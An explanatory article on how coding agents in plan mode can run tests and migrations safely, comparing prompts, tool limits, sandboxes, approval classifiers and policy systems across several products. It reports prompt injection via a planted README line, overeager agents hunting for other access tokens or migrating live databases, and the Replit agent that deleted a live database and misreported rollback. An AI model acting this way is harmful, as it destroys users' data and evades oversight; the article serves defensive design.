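# How AI agents can run experiments safely while planning under permission limits

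## Why a planning agent needs to run code, and what limits it

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit a software project's files and run commands on the computer that holds them. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Many coding agents have a planning phase, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes without making them. Some of the facts needed for a good plan can be learned only by running the code, but running code can itself change things. Product developers and researchers differ on how much a planning agent may run.

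### The model, the harness and the shell

A language model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program. The software around it, called the harness, does that. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes the harness as the layer that supplies the model with tools, memory, permission boundaries and feedback. The model and harness together make an agent. By the programmer Simon Willison's definition in *What is agentic engineering?*, agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

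A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as one that reads a file. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of a weather lookup. The harness starts the conversation by describing a weather function and how to request it. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model ends its output with a line naming the function and the city. The harness finds that line, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, as it must at every step because the model keeps nothing between steps, and the model can now answer. Coding agents work the same way with a dozen or more tools, and may repeat this loop dozens of times on one task.

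The most important tool here is the shell, the program that runs commands typed in a terminal window. For example, the command `npm test` starts a JavaScript project's tests. A shell tool gives the agent access to nearly everything on the machine, rather than a few fixed functions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, sorts the effects of tools into reading, writing and executing, and treats executing as the broadest. An unrestricted command can read secrets, contact the network, install packages or rewrite the project's history, all with the user's privileges.

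The harness checks each of the model's requests before executing it. A permission rule allows a given kind of tool call, denies it, or requires the user's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule first, then a rule that requires approval, then one that allows the call. A developer might allow `npm test` and deny commands that begin with `git push`, which use the version control system Git to publish work to a shared copy of the project. If no rule matches and the user has chosen to review actions, the harness shows the command and waits for an answer. Claude Code also has a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` for listing files, that normally run without approval.

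These rules are binding because the harness enforces them. If the developer writes "never push" in the model's instructions, that affects what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. The rules and any other technical limits together determine the agent's permission scope, which is everything it may read, write, run and contact at a given moment.

### Plan mode, subagents and sandboxes

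In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes but may not make them until a person approves the plan. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the person can approve the plan, edit its text directly, or send the agent back to keep planning. The separation is useful mainly because a wrong assumption takes a sentence to correct in a plan but an afternoon to correct after the agent has edited forty files.

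Approving a plan also widens what the agent may do. One approval option in Claude Code ends plan mode and lets the agent start editing while a classifier, a second model, reviews its actions instead of the user. For a user who picks that option, the plan may be the last thing they read before the code changes, so basing it on a guess is risky. Products differ in how strictly they enforce the ban on changes during planning. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* points Codex users who want to plan without changes to a read-only mode.

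Discussions of running code during planning often mention subagents, which are agents started by another agent. Willison, in *Subagents*, describes the mechanism as much like any other tool call. The parent agent writes a prompt, a fresh copy of the agent works on it with an empty context (the text a model works from), and the parent gets back a report. In his example, a subagent runs a long test suite and reports only the details of the failures. Anthropic notes that a subagent can also have its own tools and permissions.

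The other is the sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network hosts and secrets a running program can reach, whatever the program tries. The operating system usually enforces these limits. Importantly for experiments, OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for Codex, states that the limits cover both the agent's own file operations and the programs that a command starts, such as a package manager or a test runner. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict files and network together, because a hijacked agent could use an open network to send away the user's login keys, or use unrestricted file access to tamper with the system until it had a network connection. Sandboxes range from a light wrapper around single commands to a separate virtual machine with its own operating system.

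### An invented example: a new version of a database library

In this invented example, a shop keeps 40,000 orders in a database, and its software accesses the database through version 1 of a library. Version 2 stores dates in a different format, so a colleague has written a script, `migrate.py`, that rewrites every stored order. The project also contains a README, a test suite that developers run with `make test`, and a `.env` file with the live database's password. A developer puts an agent in plan mode and asks it to plan the move to version 2. The agent must find out whether the test suite still passes with version 2 and whether the migration script keeps every row.

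The agent can learn much of this by reading. The project's list of dependencies shows which version of the library it uses. A text search finds the files that call the library, and the release notes, if complete, list the functions that version 2 drops. The agent might also read `migrate.py` and find that the script skips any order whose date it cannot interpret.

To find out how many of the 40,000 orders have such a date, somebody has to run the script on a copy of the data or at least query the database, which is also a command. The tests raise the same problem. The agent can predict from the text alone that a test will fail because it calls a function that no longer exists. It cannot establish that the remaining tests pass, because that depends on which other packages the installer brings in with version 2 and on behaviour changes missing from the release notes.

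The person who has to approve a plan cannot tell a right prediction from a wrong one by looking at it. This remains true with a more capable model, which will predict better and may nearly always be right on a small project with careful release notes. Running the code produces results that can count as evidence, such as a list of passed and failed tests or row counts from before and after. Fu and colleagues make this the main argument for building agents around code, since a harness can capture what a program did and feed the result into the next step. Running code this way is ordinary practice outside plan mode. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, already described coding agents that run experiments to find working solutions.

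But each of these experiments also changes something. Installing version 2 may overwrite version 1 on the developer's machine, tests often write to a database, and the migration script alters rows. An agent that obeys a strict ban on changes can't run any of these experiments on the originals, and whether it may run them on copies depends on what the harness offers.

### Four sources of harm

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system for approving agents' shell commands. Their paper, *Shall We Approve?*, begins with a developer who makes an honest request. Even then, things can go wrong in four ways, all of which can happen in the shop.

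`migrate.py` reads the database address from a settings file, and the agent can mistake the live database at that address for a test copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of error as misjudging the "blast radius" of an action, for instance by treating a shared resource as one reserved for tests. Mistakes with files are often easy to undo, because Claude Code saves a file before editing it and can restore the old contents. Anthropic points out that these saved copies don't cover databases.

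The agent can also act beyond the request. Suppose the developer asks only whether the tests pass, and the tests stop because they need a password. The agent searches the project, finds `.env` and logs in to the live database. It might do this even if it understands what the password opens. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, and its internal incident log includes a case similar to the shop's, in which an agent attempted migrations against a production (live) database. In another case adapted from the log, an agent hit an authentication error and searched configuration files for other access tokens.

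A third danger is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to redirect it. For example, someone could add a line to the shop's README saying that the test setup requires sending the contents of `.env` to a certain web address. The model receives that line as text, just as it receives the developer's request, and may act on it. *Authority Is Not a String* lists the places where such a line can appear. Any contributor to a project can modify its README, and some harnesses automatically load a file of agent instructions from the project. Command output can also contain injected instructions, for example when someone has tampered with a test runner so that it prints them. An agent can therefore encounter planted instructions just by reading files, but running code exposes it to another source of them, and a shell gives it far more ways to carry them out.

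Finally, a script that looks harmless may do harm. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete old build products and build again. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes. In one of their two sample projects, `clean` removes the build folder; in the other, it removes the source code and the project's history. In the shop, `make test` might begin by wiping whichever database the settings file points to. An agent can cause this damage even if it read the request correctly, stayed within it, was not redirected by hidden text, and never opened the Makefile. Installing version 2 carries the same risk, since a package from the internet can contain harmful code.

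Anthropic's list has a different fourth entry, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for such misalignment. Such a model would presumably do its damage through the same shell, and Anthropic's defence is to block the action, as with the other causes.

### Approval and containment

Harnesses limit these harms with two controls that are easy to confuse because both are called "permissions". Approval determines whether a command runs, and containment limits what the command can reach once it does. Anthropic makes this distinction in its guide to sandboxing, where it describes a classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

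The approver, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a classifier, has to decide whether to allow each command, and it can err in both directions. If it allows `make test` and the Makefile wipes a database, approval offers no further protection, because the command runs with whatever access the environment gives it. Refusing a harmless test run is a false block, and it leaves the agent to plan without the test result.

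Containment does not depend on judging whether an action is harmful. If the sandbox has no network route to the live database, the wipe fails whether the cause is a slip by the agent, a planted line in the README or a bad Makefile. But containment cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted effects inside the boundary. A sandbox that lets the agent write to the project folder also lets a script delete it. Internet access lets a script leak anything the agent can read, but blocking it may keep the package installer from fetching version 2. An approver can, at least in principle, tell wanted effects from unwanted ones, which depends on the task. Wu and colleagues observe that deleting the same files can be required in one task and disastrous in another.

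Many products use both. Codex by default runs routine commands inside a sandbox and stops for approval when a command needs to go beyond it. How to divide the work between the two controls during planning is less settled, and there are five main positions:

1. The planning agent runs nothing that could change the project, and its plan lists the test result and the row count as things to check later.
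2. The agent may propose any command, and the test run and the trial migration go ahead if an approver lets them.
3. The agent may run whatever it likes inside a sandbox that holds a copy of the orders and has no access to the live database or its password.
4. The planning agent only reads, and hands both questions to an experiment subagent, which runs throwaway code in an isolated workspace, such as a worktree (a second working directory of the same git repository, with its own files and branch), and returns a report.
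5. The harness takes a snapshot of the environment, runs the command, examines what it did, and rolls the environment back to the snapshot if the result is unacceptable.

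## Planning without running any code

The most cautious position is that a planning agent should only read. It may open files, search them and look things up, but it changes nothing until a person has approved the plan. This is attractive because the developer only has to judge the written plan, and does so before anything in the project has changed. Under any looser rule, somebody has to judge individual commands, and a name such as `make clean` does not show what the command will delete.

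The guarantee that nothing changes before approval is also easy to state. Developers can rely on it without knowing which commands the harness treats as safe or how good its classifier is.

Grida's *Plan Mode*, a specification from a developer of design software, gives the fullest version of the argument. Users who cannot yet describe what they want can often recognise a good plan when they read one. The plan therefore has to be "decision-complete", leaving no decisions to whoever carries it out, so that approving it is a real choice. The agent may propose to leave planning but must not be able to do so by itself. If it could grant itself write access, the ban on changes would depend on the agent choosing to follow it.

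Read-only planning also limits the damage a planted instruction can do, but it does not protect secrets. An agent that can read `.env` and fetch web pages can leak a password from that file by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

### The Replit deletion and what the company changed

Planning modes spread in mid-2025. *From vibe coding to vibe planning* (Sawers, 2025) reports that Anthropic added one to Claude Code in June and that the coding assistant Continue launched its own in July. Before that, users told the agent in their prompts not to write code. Wilfred Kasekende, who writes about Claude Code, recalled starting or ending prompts with "Do not code, just make suggestions", and said this generally worked.

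That July, an instruction of this kind failed badly while the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform that hosts apps and provides an agent to build them. Despite a "code and action freeze", the agent deleted his project's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin got the data back, though Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized* that the agent had wrongly told him a rollback would not work.

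As far as the reports show, the freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the platform enforced it. Sawers traces the damage to the design of Replit apps, which used a single database for both development and live customer data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate the two, to improve rollback, and to build a "planning/chat-only mode". The separate databases arrived within days, and Replit (2025) released Plan mode on 5 September.

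Either measure might have prevented Lemkin's loss, but a planning mode protects a project only while it is on. Replit's *April 3, 2026* (2026) describes a fix for a fault in which the platform "silently ignored" users who switched Plan mode on in the middle of a conversation, so they could believe the agent was restricted when it was not. A separate live database protects the data in every mode.

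Replit's later choices support the same conclusion. By November 2026, planning on Replit no longer needed a separate mode. Users ask for a plan in ordinary language and have to say explicitly if they don't want it implemented, which is the position Kasekende started in. Replit kept the database separation. According to its documentation as of December 2026, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data through a replica, a continually updated copy that accepts no changes. When a user publishes a new version, Replit can first apply the database changes to a temporary copy of the live environment, where the user can test the app. Column deletions still reach the live database at publication, so a careless approval can lose data.

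### Prompts, tool lists and sandboxes

Developers of coding agents enforce read-only planning in three ways, and the differences matter when a model ignores its instructions.

The weakest way to restrict an agent during planning is a reminder in the prompt. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, expected Claude Code's tools to become read-only during planning. Instead, the tools for writing files remained available, and the harness kept inserting reminders not to edit anything except the plan file. The agent apparently used the ordinary editing tool to write the plan. Ronacher, a programmer who does not use plan mode, concluded that a user could get much the same behaviour by pasting in a short prompt. If a model disregards such a reminder, only the permission rules that apply outside plan mode can stop it.

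Anthropic now describes a firmer limit. It states that, as of November 2026, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permission checks. GitHub's Copilot CLI may have had a similar weakness. In a *Bug Report*, one user described an agent that changed code while in plan mode. The fix was correct, but it was already in the project's main branch when the user discovered it.

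A stronger method is for the harness to block tool calls. During planning, AgentScope, a framework for building agents, accepts calls only to read-only tools and to four tools for managing the plan and its task list. It rejects any other call and returns a note to the model. AgentScope gives the agent a special tool for writing its plan, because the general file-writing tool would let it write anywhere. The open-source agent OpenCode instead denies its planning agent all edits outside a folder for plans. A model that tries to edit the source code despite its instructions gets an error.

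This protection depends on which tools the agent keeps. Continue removes file editing and the terminal but leaves every tool the user has connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside services). If one of those tools can update a database row, so can the planning agent. In principle, Google's Gemini CLI closes this gap by supporting read-only MCP tools in its plan mode (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). AgentScope's developers acknowledge that a subagent started during planning does not inherit the restriction. A parent agent that cannot write may therefore be able to start a subagent that can.

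In a read-only sandbox, the operating system blocks writes to disk regardless of which program or command attempts them. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists a built-in profile of this kind for Codex. The protection holds even if the model ignores its instructions or the list of tools is incomplete. However, the sandbox must be configured correctly, and it must also restrict network access, because a read-only disk doesn't protect a database on another machine. Codex blocks network access by default.

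Codex's plan mode, however, does not turn this sandbox on. Users enter plan mode with `/plan` or a keyboard shortcut, and OpenAI's *Codex Manual* treats the sandbox as a separate setting. Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Planning Mode in Practice* in March that only the prompt banned changes and no sandbox enforced the ban. Vaughan found that the model almost always obeyed, but still advised creating a throwaway Git branch before planning high-stakes work in unfamiliar code. This caution is reasonable because Codex's `Auto` preset lets the agent edit files in the working directory without asking, so a planning agent that disregarded the prompt could edit them. A Codex user who wants an enforced ban also has to select read-only mode.

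Grida calls a ban stated only in the prompt "leaky" and prefers that the harness remove the tools, or use a sandbox where it can't remove them. Developers seem to be moving in that general direction. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that rules about agents' behaviour were shifting from prompt text to configuration.

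### What current products count as read-only

Products that advertise planning without changes differ most in how they handle the shell. Some third-party guides, such as dsebastien's *Claude Code Permissions*, list Claude Code's shell tool as blocked in plan mode, but Anthropic's own pages contradict this. In May 2026 Anthropic described the planning agent as running "read-only shell commands", and by November it said only that the agent runs shell commands to explore. Commands outside the built-in read-only set need approval from the user or, by default, a classifier. In terminal sessions with bypass available, nearly all of these commands run unchecked. Claude Code's plan mode is therefore only partly read-only, since the agent can run a test suite.

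Codex sets different limits. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, the January 2026 text of its plan-mode instructions, permits tests and builds that write caches or build products, as long as they don't change files tracked by Git. It forbids formatters that rewrite code and anything one would reasonably call "doing the work". Plan mode in CoCo Desktop, a coding agent from the cloud database company Snowflake, is stricter. According to *Agent mode and Plan mode*, it allows a few kinds of command and query but not installs or builds.

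| Product | As of | Allowed while planning | Ruled out while planning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | December 2025 | Reading, searching, fetching web pages, all MCP tools | File edits, all terminal commands | Continue |
| Codex | January 2026 | Reading, plus tests and builds that write only caches or build products | Edits to files that Git tracks | OpenAI |
| Gemini CLI | March 2026 | Reading, searching, read-only MCP tools | File edits, except to its own plans | Kipruto and colleagues |
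| CoCo Desktop | August 2026 | Reading, commands such as `ls` and `git log`, `SELECT` queries | File edits, installs, builds, commits | Snowflake |
| Claude Code | November 2026 | Reading, read-only commands, other commands after review | Edits to the source code | Anthropic |
| OpenCode | Undated | Reading, shell commands | Edits outside the plan folder | OpenCode, AgentScope |
| AgentScope | Undated | Reading, and the shell if a developer enables it | All other tools, apart from those for managing the plan | AgentScope |

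Continue and Codex have different rules about whether an agent may run tests in "plan mode", so a developer who moves from Continue to Codex and expects the same rules will be wrong.

### Effects that a command's name does not reveal

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "read-only", which describes what a command does, while harnesses mostly decide what to allow by the name of the tool or command. AgentScope's plan mode, according to its documentation, goes by tool name. The `execute` tool can either list a folder or delete it, so the framework turns the shell off by default. If developers turn it back on, the framework adds an instruction to the prompt telling the agent only to read. AgentScope calls the resulting guarantee "softer" and recommends also using a sandboxed file system.

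Checking the command inside the shell call helps but is not always enough. Snowflake gives `find` as an example of a read-only command. Normally `find` lists files that match a pattern, but with the option `-delete` it deletes them. A careful harness can check for that option. Database queries are harder to check. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, a `SELECT` query can call a stored function that changes rows, and the query's text may not show this.

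A strict read-only rule also excludes harmless commands. Most test runs write a cache or a few build files, so the rule forbids them, and the agent loses the most useful evidence it could have had. OpenAI's exception for untracked files is sensible for source code, because Git can show and undo unwanted changes to tracked files, and developers can regenerate a cache.

The rule against editing tracked files does not protect data well, because Git does not track the database. If `make test` wiped the shop's database, the agent that ran it would not have broken this rule. The prompt also forbids commands whose purpose is to carry out the plan, but the agent ran this one to test the plan. Once a product lets a planning agent run tests, it loses the simple guarantee that comes from running no code, and somebody has to judge commands again.

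### Plans with untested assumptions

An agent can still check a lot by reading alone. Kipruto and colleagues recommend Gemini CLI's reading and searching tools to "validate assumptions", and they suggest using plan mode to research a database migration. But an agent cannot tell whether tests pass without running them. Snowflake recommends Plan mode for moving a project to a new framework and Agent mode for running tests, so a user who follows both recommendations approves the migration plan before the agent has run any tests against the new framework.

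Defenders of read-only planning can reasonably reply that the plan can list its assumptions and the agent can test them after approval. Several products already instruct their agents to do this. Snowflake's plans include a section on how to verify the work, and OpenAI's prompt requires explicit assumptions, test commands and acceptance criteria. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a guide to plans for long tasks, assumes that the agent carrying out the plan can run the project and its tests.

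The reply works well when a failed assumption wastes only a few minutes and doesn't affect the rest of the plan. It requires the agent to run the checks before making the edits that depend on them, and to stop if a check fails. An agent that edits forty files before discovering that the library does not install has wasted hours, even though it followed its plan.

The harder case is a result that would change which plan the person wants. Grida and OpenAI both ask for plans that leave no decisions to the implementer. A plan with an untested assumption can meet that standard only if it specifies what to do for each possible result, and three independent yes-or-no assumptions already give eight combinations. Most plans will not cover them all. When a missing combination turns up, the approved plan no longer fits, but the approval has already given the agent wider permissions. Read-only planning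 was attractive because the person had to make only one decision, and now they have to make a second after the agent has started work. Even the first decision protects the project only if people are willing to reject a bad plan.

For the shop, a read-only agent could still write a plan that the developer can safely approve. The agent would first copy the orders, install version 2 in a separate folder and run the tests with the settings file pointing to the copy. It would then run `migrate.py` on that copy, compare row counts and stop if fewer than 40,000 orders are migrated. It would change the shop's own code or live data only after completing both steps.

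Suppose the agent finds that the script cannot interpret the dates on 312 orders. It stops at the second step, and the developer has to choose between repairing the dates by hand and extending the script. If the plan had included this number, the developer could have made that choice at approval. The developer has to do one more round of review, but no data is lost. If the plan had instead put the live migration first and the row count last, the developer would have learned about the 312 orders only after they had gone missing from the live database.

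Without running any of the project's code, the agent could narrow down the shop's question about the migration, but not the one about the test suite. A `SELECT` query could count the orders whose dates do not fit the format `migrate.py` expects. Snowflake allows such queries during planning, and on Replit the agent could send one to the replica. The accuracy of the count would depend on how well the agent understood the script, but the developer would have a number before deciding.

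## Running the commands that a reviewer approves

The planning agent could not tell from reading alone whether the shop's tests pass with version 2 of the library. A harness can let the agent run the tests if an approver judges each command first. Supporters of this approach point out that an approver, unlike a sandbox, can consider what the user asked for.

Approval also needs no special environment. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists no required isolation for plan mode or for auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance by comparison, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

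People also seem to review plans more closely than individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they are shown. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Still, the gap is a decent reason to have a classifier judge the commands and a person judge the plan.

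### The path of one command through plan mode

Suppose the agent is in plan mode and asks to run `make test`. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code goes through roughly these steps until one of them settles the matter:

1. A hook, which is a check that the developer has attached to tool calls, can refuse the command.
2. If a deny rule matches, Claude Code refuses the command.
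3. If an ask rule matches, the user decides.
4. If an allow rule matches, or the command belongs to the built-in read-only set, it runs.
5. Any other command goes to the classifier if auto mode is available. If it isn't, or if the user has turned off classifier review during planning, Claude Code shows the command to the user and waits.

If no rule covers `make test`, the command goes to the classifier, which is the last step. If the classifier approves it, the tests run and the agent can use their output in the plan. Web searches and page fetches go through the same process. Plan mode still blocks edits to the source code, even if an allow rule covers them.

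Agents often join several commands into one line. Anthropic explains that Claude Code splits such a line and checks each command separately. The line runs without review only if every command qualifies, and a deny rule that matches any command blocks the whole line. If Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it does not treat that command as read-only.

### What the classifier is shown

The classifier reads the user's messages, `CLAUDE.md` (a file of project instructions), and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and all tool output.

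Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If the shop's README tells the agent to send `.env` to some web address, the classifier doesn't receive that line. It can still refuse the upload because the developer didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

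Anthropic also tested other inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse on a set of real overeager actions. Given only tool calls, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The chosen inputs leave out tool results, so if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

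These exclusions apply to requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks actions as part of the agent's own model requests. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it.

In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding, which removes most of the false blocks. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would really do. For example, when the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, which it has from the earlier tool call.

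The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic sorts the classifier's rules by how far a user can override them. Some block unconditionally, including the built-in rule against sending private data outside. Others block unless an exception applies or the user has asked for exactly this action. For example, a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared copy, needs a request such as "force-push this branch", because "clean up the repo" is not specific enough. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can disappear when the harness condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

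In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. This mistake seems especially likely during planning, because a developer who asks for a migration plan has mentioned a migration without asking anyone to run it.

### Broad allow rules and default limits

A classifier helps only with the commands that reach it, and many users have written allow rules that would let most commands bypass it. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any program.

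Auto mode therefore suspends rules that permit arbitrary code, including blanket shell access, wildcard rules for interpreters and rules for package managers' run commands. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force. The broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode, so a developer who wants the classifier to review commands during planning would do better to delete them. Anthropic notes that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that its author did not anticipate, and offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier in auto mode.

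Anthropic publishes the classifier's default rules. These are the ones most likely to matter for an experiment:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Installing dependencies that the project's manifest or lock file declares | Allowed |
| File operations in the working directory | Allowed |
| Web requests that only read | Allowed |
| Downloading code and executing it | Blocked |
| Production deployments and migrations | Blocked |
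| Deleting files in `/tmp` or another shared scratch folder by wildcard | Blocked |
| Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session | Blocked |
| Git commands that would discard uncommitted changes | Blocked |

The rule about `/tmp` matters because other programs keep files there too, and a wildcard can match theirs. An agent that has finished an experiment can still delete its own scratch folder by giving the exact path. Claude Code's defaults often require this kind of precision. They also block a forced recursive delete when the classifier can't determine its target from the conversation, and the agent can clear the block by writing out the path.

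After a refusal, the agent is usually told which rule the classifier applied, and it is supposed to look for a safer way to get the result. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier switches back on once the user approves the action. If there is no user to ask, the action stays refused and the agent continues without it. A planning agent may then produce a plan with one more untested assumption, which is much better than abandoning the session.

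### Auto-review in Codex

Codex has to ask a reviewer before it does anything outside the sandbox's limits, such as reaching the network or writing outside the permitted folders. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. The page calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox keeps the same limits. If a developer planned in Codex's read-only mode with this setting on, the second agent would decide whether to allow any test run that needs to write a cache.

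Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because the main agent is trying to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

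OpenAI's reviewer sees more than Claude Code's classifier does. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to look things up, but rarely does. Seeing tool outputs lets the reviewer base its decisions on the results of earlier commands, but it also exposes the reviewer to any instructions planted in those outputs, which Anthropic wanted to avoid.

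When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer can refuse the retry too. Trębacz and colleagues say that the approach "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems, and they do not expect it to provide guarantees.

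### Policies written before the agent starts

Some researchers want to keep the judgement without having a model make the final decision. A model or a person writes a policy for the task, and ordinary code checks every tool call against it, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a prototype called Conseca. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and context that the developer trusts, such as file and folder names. The model then writes limits on each command, with a reason that a person can check. In one example, it allows `rm`, the delete command, only on paths under `/tmp`, because the task is to organise files and only temporary ones should be deleted. Text the agent reads later cannot change these limits.

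On 20 office and file-management tasks, an agent with no policy completed an average of 14.0 over five trials. Under a fixed policy that banned all changes, it completed none, because every task required writing something. With Conseca, it completed 12.0 and still refused to forward security emails when the task gave it no reason to forward them. The tasks were synthetic and the agent was basic, so the exact numbers mean little for coding, but the zero shows how severely a blanket ban on changes can limit an agent.

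Conseca's weakness is that it has to predict which actions a task will need. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it struggles when those actions depend on data the agent hasn't read yet. This is often the case in planning, where an agent learns which experiment it needs only after reading the code.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the policy change during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool, depending on the arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Progent applies an update automatically only if the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't. It checks this condition with a solver, a program that settles logical questions. Any other update needs approval, either from a person or from a fixed setting.

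In Progent's email example, the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. Progent can then limit Slack messages to that recipient without anyone's approval. If a planted line in an email leads the model to request permission to email a stranger, the solver detects that this would expand the agent's permissions, and someone has to approve it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions in banking, travel and office tasks, only 6% of updates needed approval. Even with every expansion accepted, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with Progent, compared with 39.9% without it.

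*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the guarantees are only as good as the policies, and that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand. It also warns that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but that protection is lost if the approver accepts everything.

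Coding agents run shell commands, which are harder to restrict than most of the tool calls in AgentDojo's tasks. A rule can fix an email's recipient because the email tool has a separate field for it, but a shell tool accepts a line of text that starts other programs. Even if a policy allows only `make test`, it can't specify what the Makefile does when the command runs.

### When the text does not show the effect

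All of these approvers judge a command before it runs, but the command's text may not show what it will do. For example, `make clean` looks the same in both of Wu and colleagues' sample projects, and an approver would have to read the Makefile to find out what it does in each. But Claude Code removes file contents from its classifier's input, so the classifier has information about a Makefile that existed before the session only if the user or the project instructions describe it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action when it lacks context about the environment.

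To supply that context, Anthropic lets users describe their infrastructure to the classifier in ordinary prose, as they would to a new engineer, including which databases hold sensitive data and which machines count as production. Claude Code also collects some facts itself. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any.

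Some evidence suggests that this helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as the state of the repository and whether it was public. On a held-out set of attacks, the classifier then caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

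The reply works for facts that someone can state in advance or that a harness can look up easily. It is much weaker for effects that depend on a project's own scripts. Codex's reviewer could open the Makefile, but the Makefile may call another script whose behaviour depends on a settings file, and at some point tracing these files takes as much work as the experiment. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by running the command first and judging its observed effects.

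In the shop example, the classifier would see only the developer's request for a plan and the command `make test`. It would probably approve the command because it is so common. But if the Makefile begins by wiping whichever database the settings file names, running it would delete the shop's orders. If the developer had told the classifier that the settings file points to the live database, it would have had a reason for caution. Without the Makefile, though, it still could not distinguish a safe test run from a harmful one, so it would have to block both or risk approving a harmful one.

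Installing version 2 is less dangerous, but it is not clear that the default permission allows it. That permission covers dependencies that the project declares, and the shop's project declares version 1. The agent cannot change that declaration because planning blocks edits. The classifier would have to decide from the request, which names version 2. Installing it in a separate folder should be easier to approve than overwriting version 1.

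The default rules block production migrations, but the command `python migrate.py` doesn't show which database it will change. Unless the user names specific targets, the classifier treats machines with `prod` in their name as sensitive, so the name of a live database called `orders` would not mark it as sensitive.

A careful agent can make the command easier to judge. It could ask to copy the orders into a test database, write a second settings file in a scratch folder, and run the script with that file, assuming the script accepts one. The classifier receives all of these requests, including the address of the copy. If it approves them, the developer learns about the 312 unreadable dates before approving the plan. The live orders are safe because the agent proposed working on a copy. If it had only asked to run `migrate.py`, their safety would have depended on the classifier's guess about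 which database the script would open.

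## Running anything inside a sandbox

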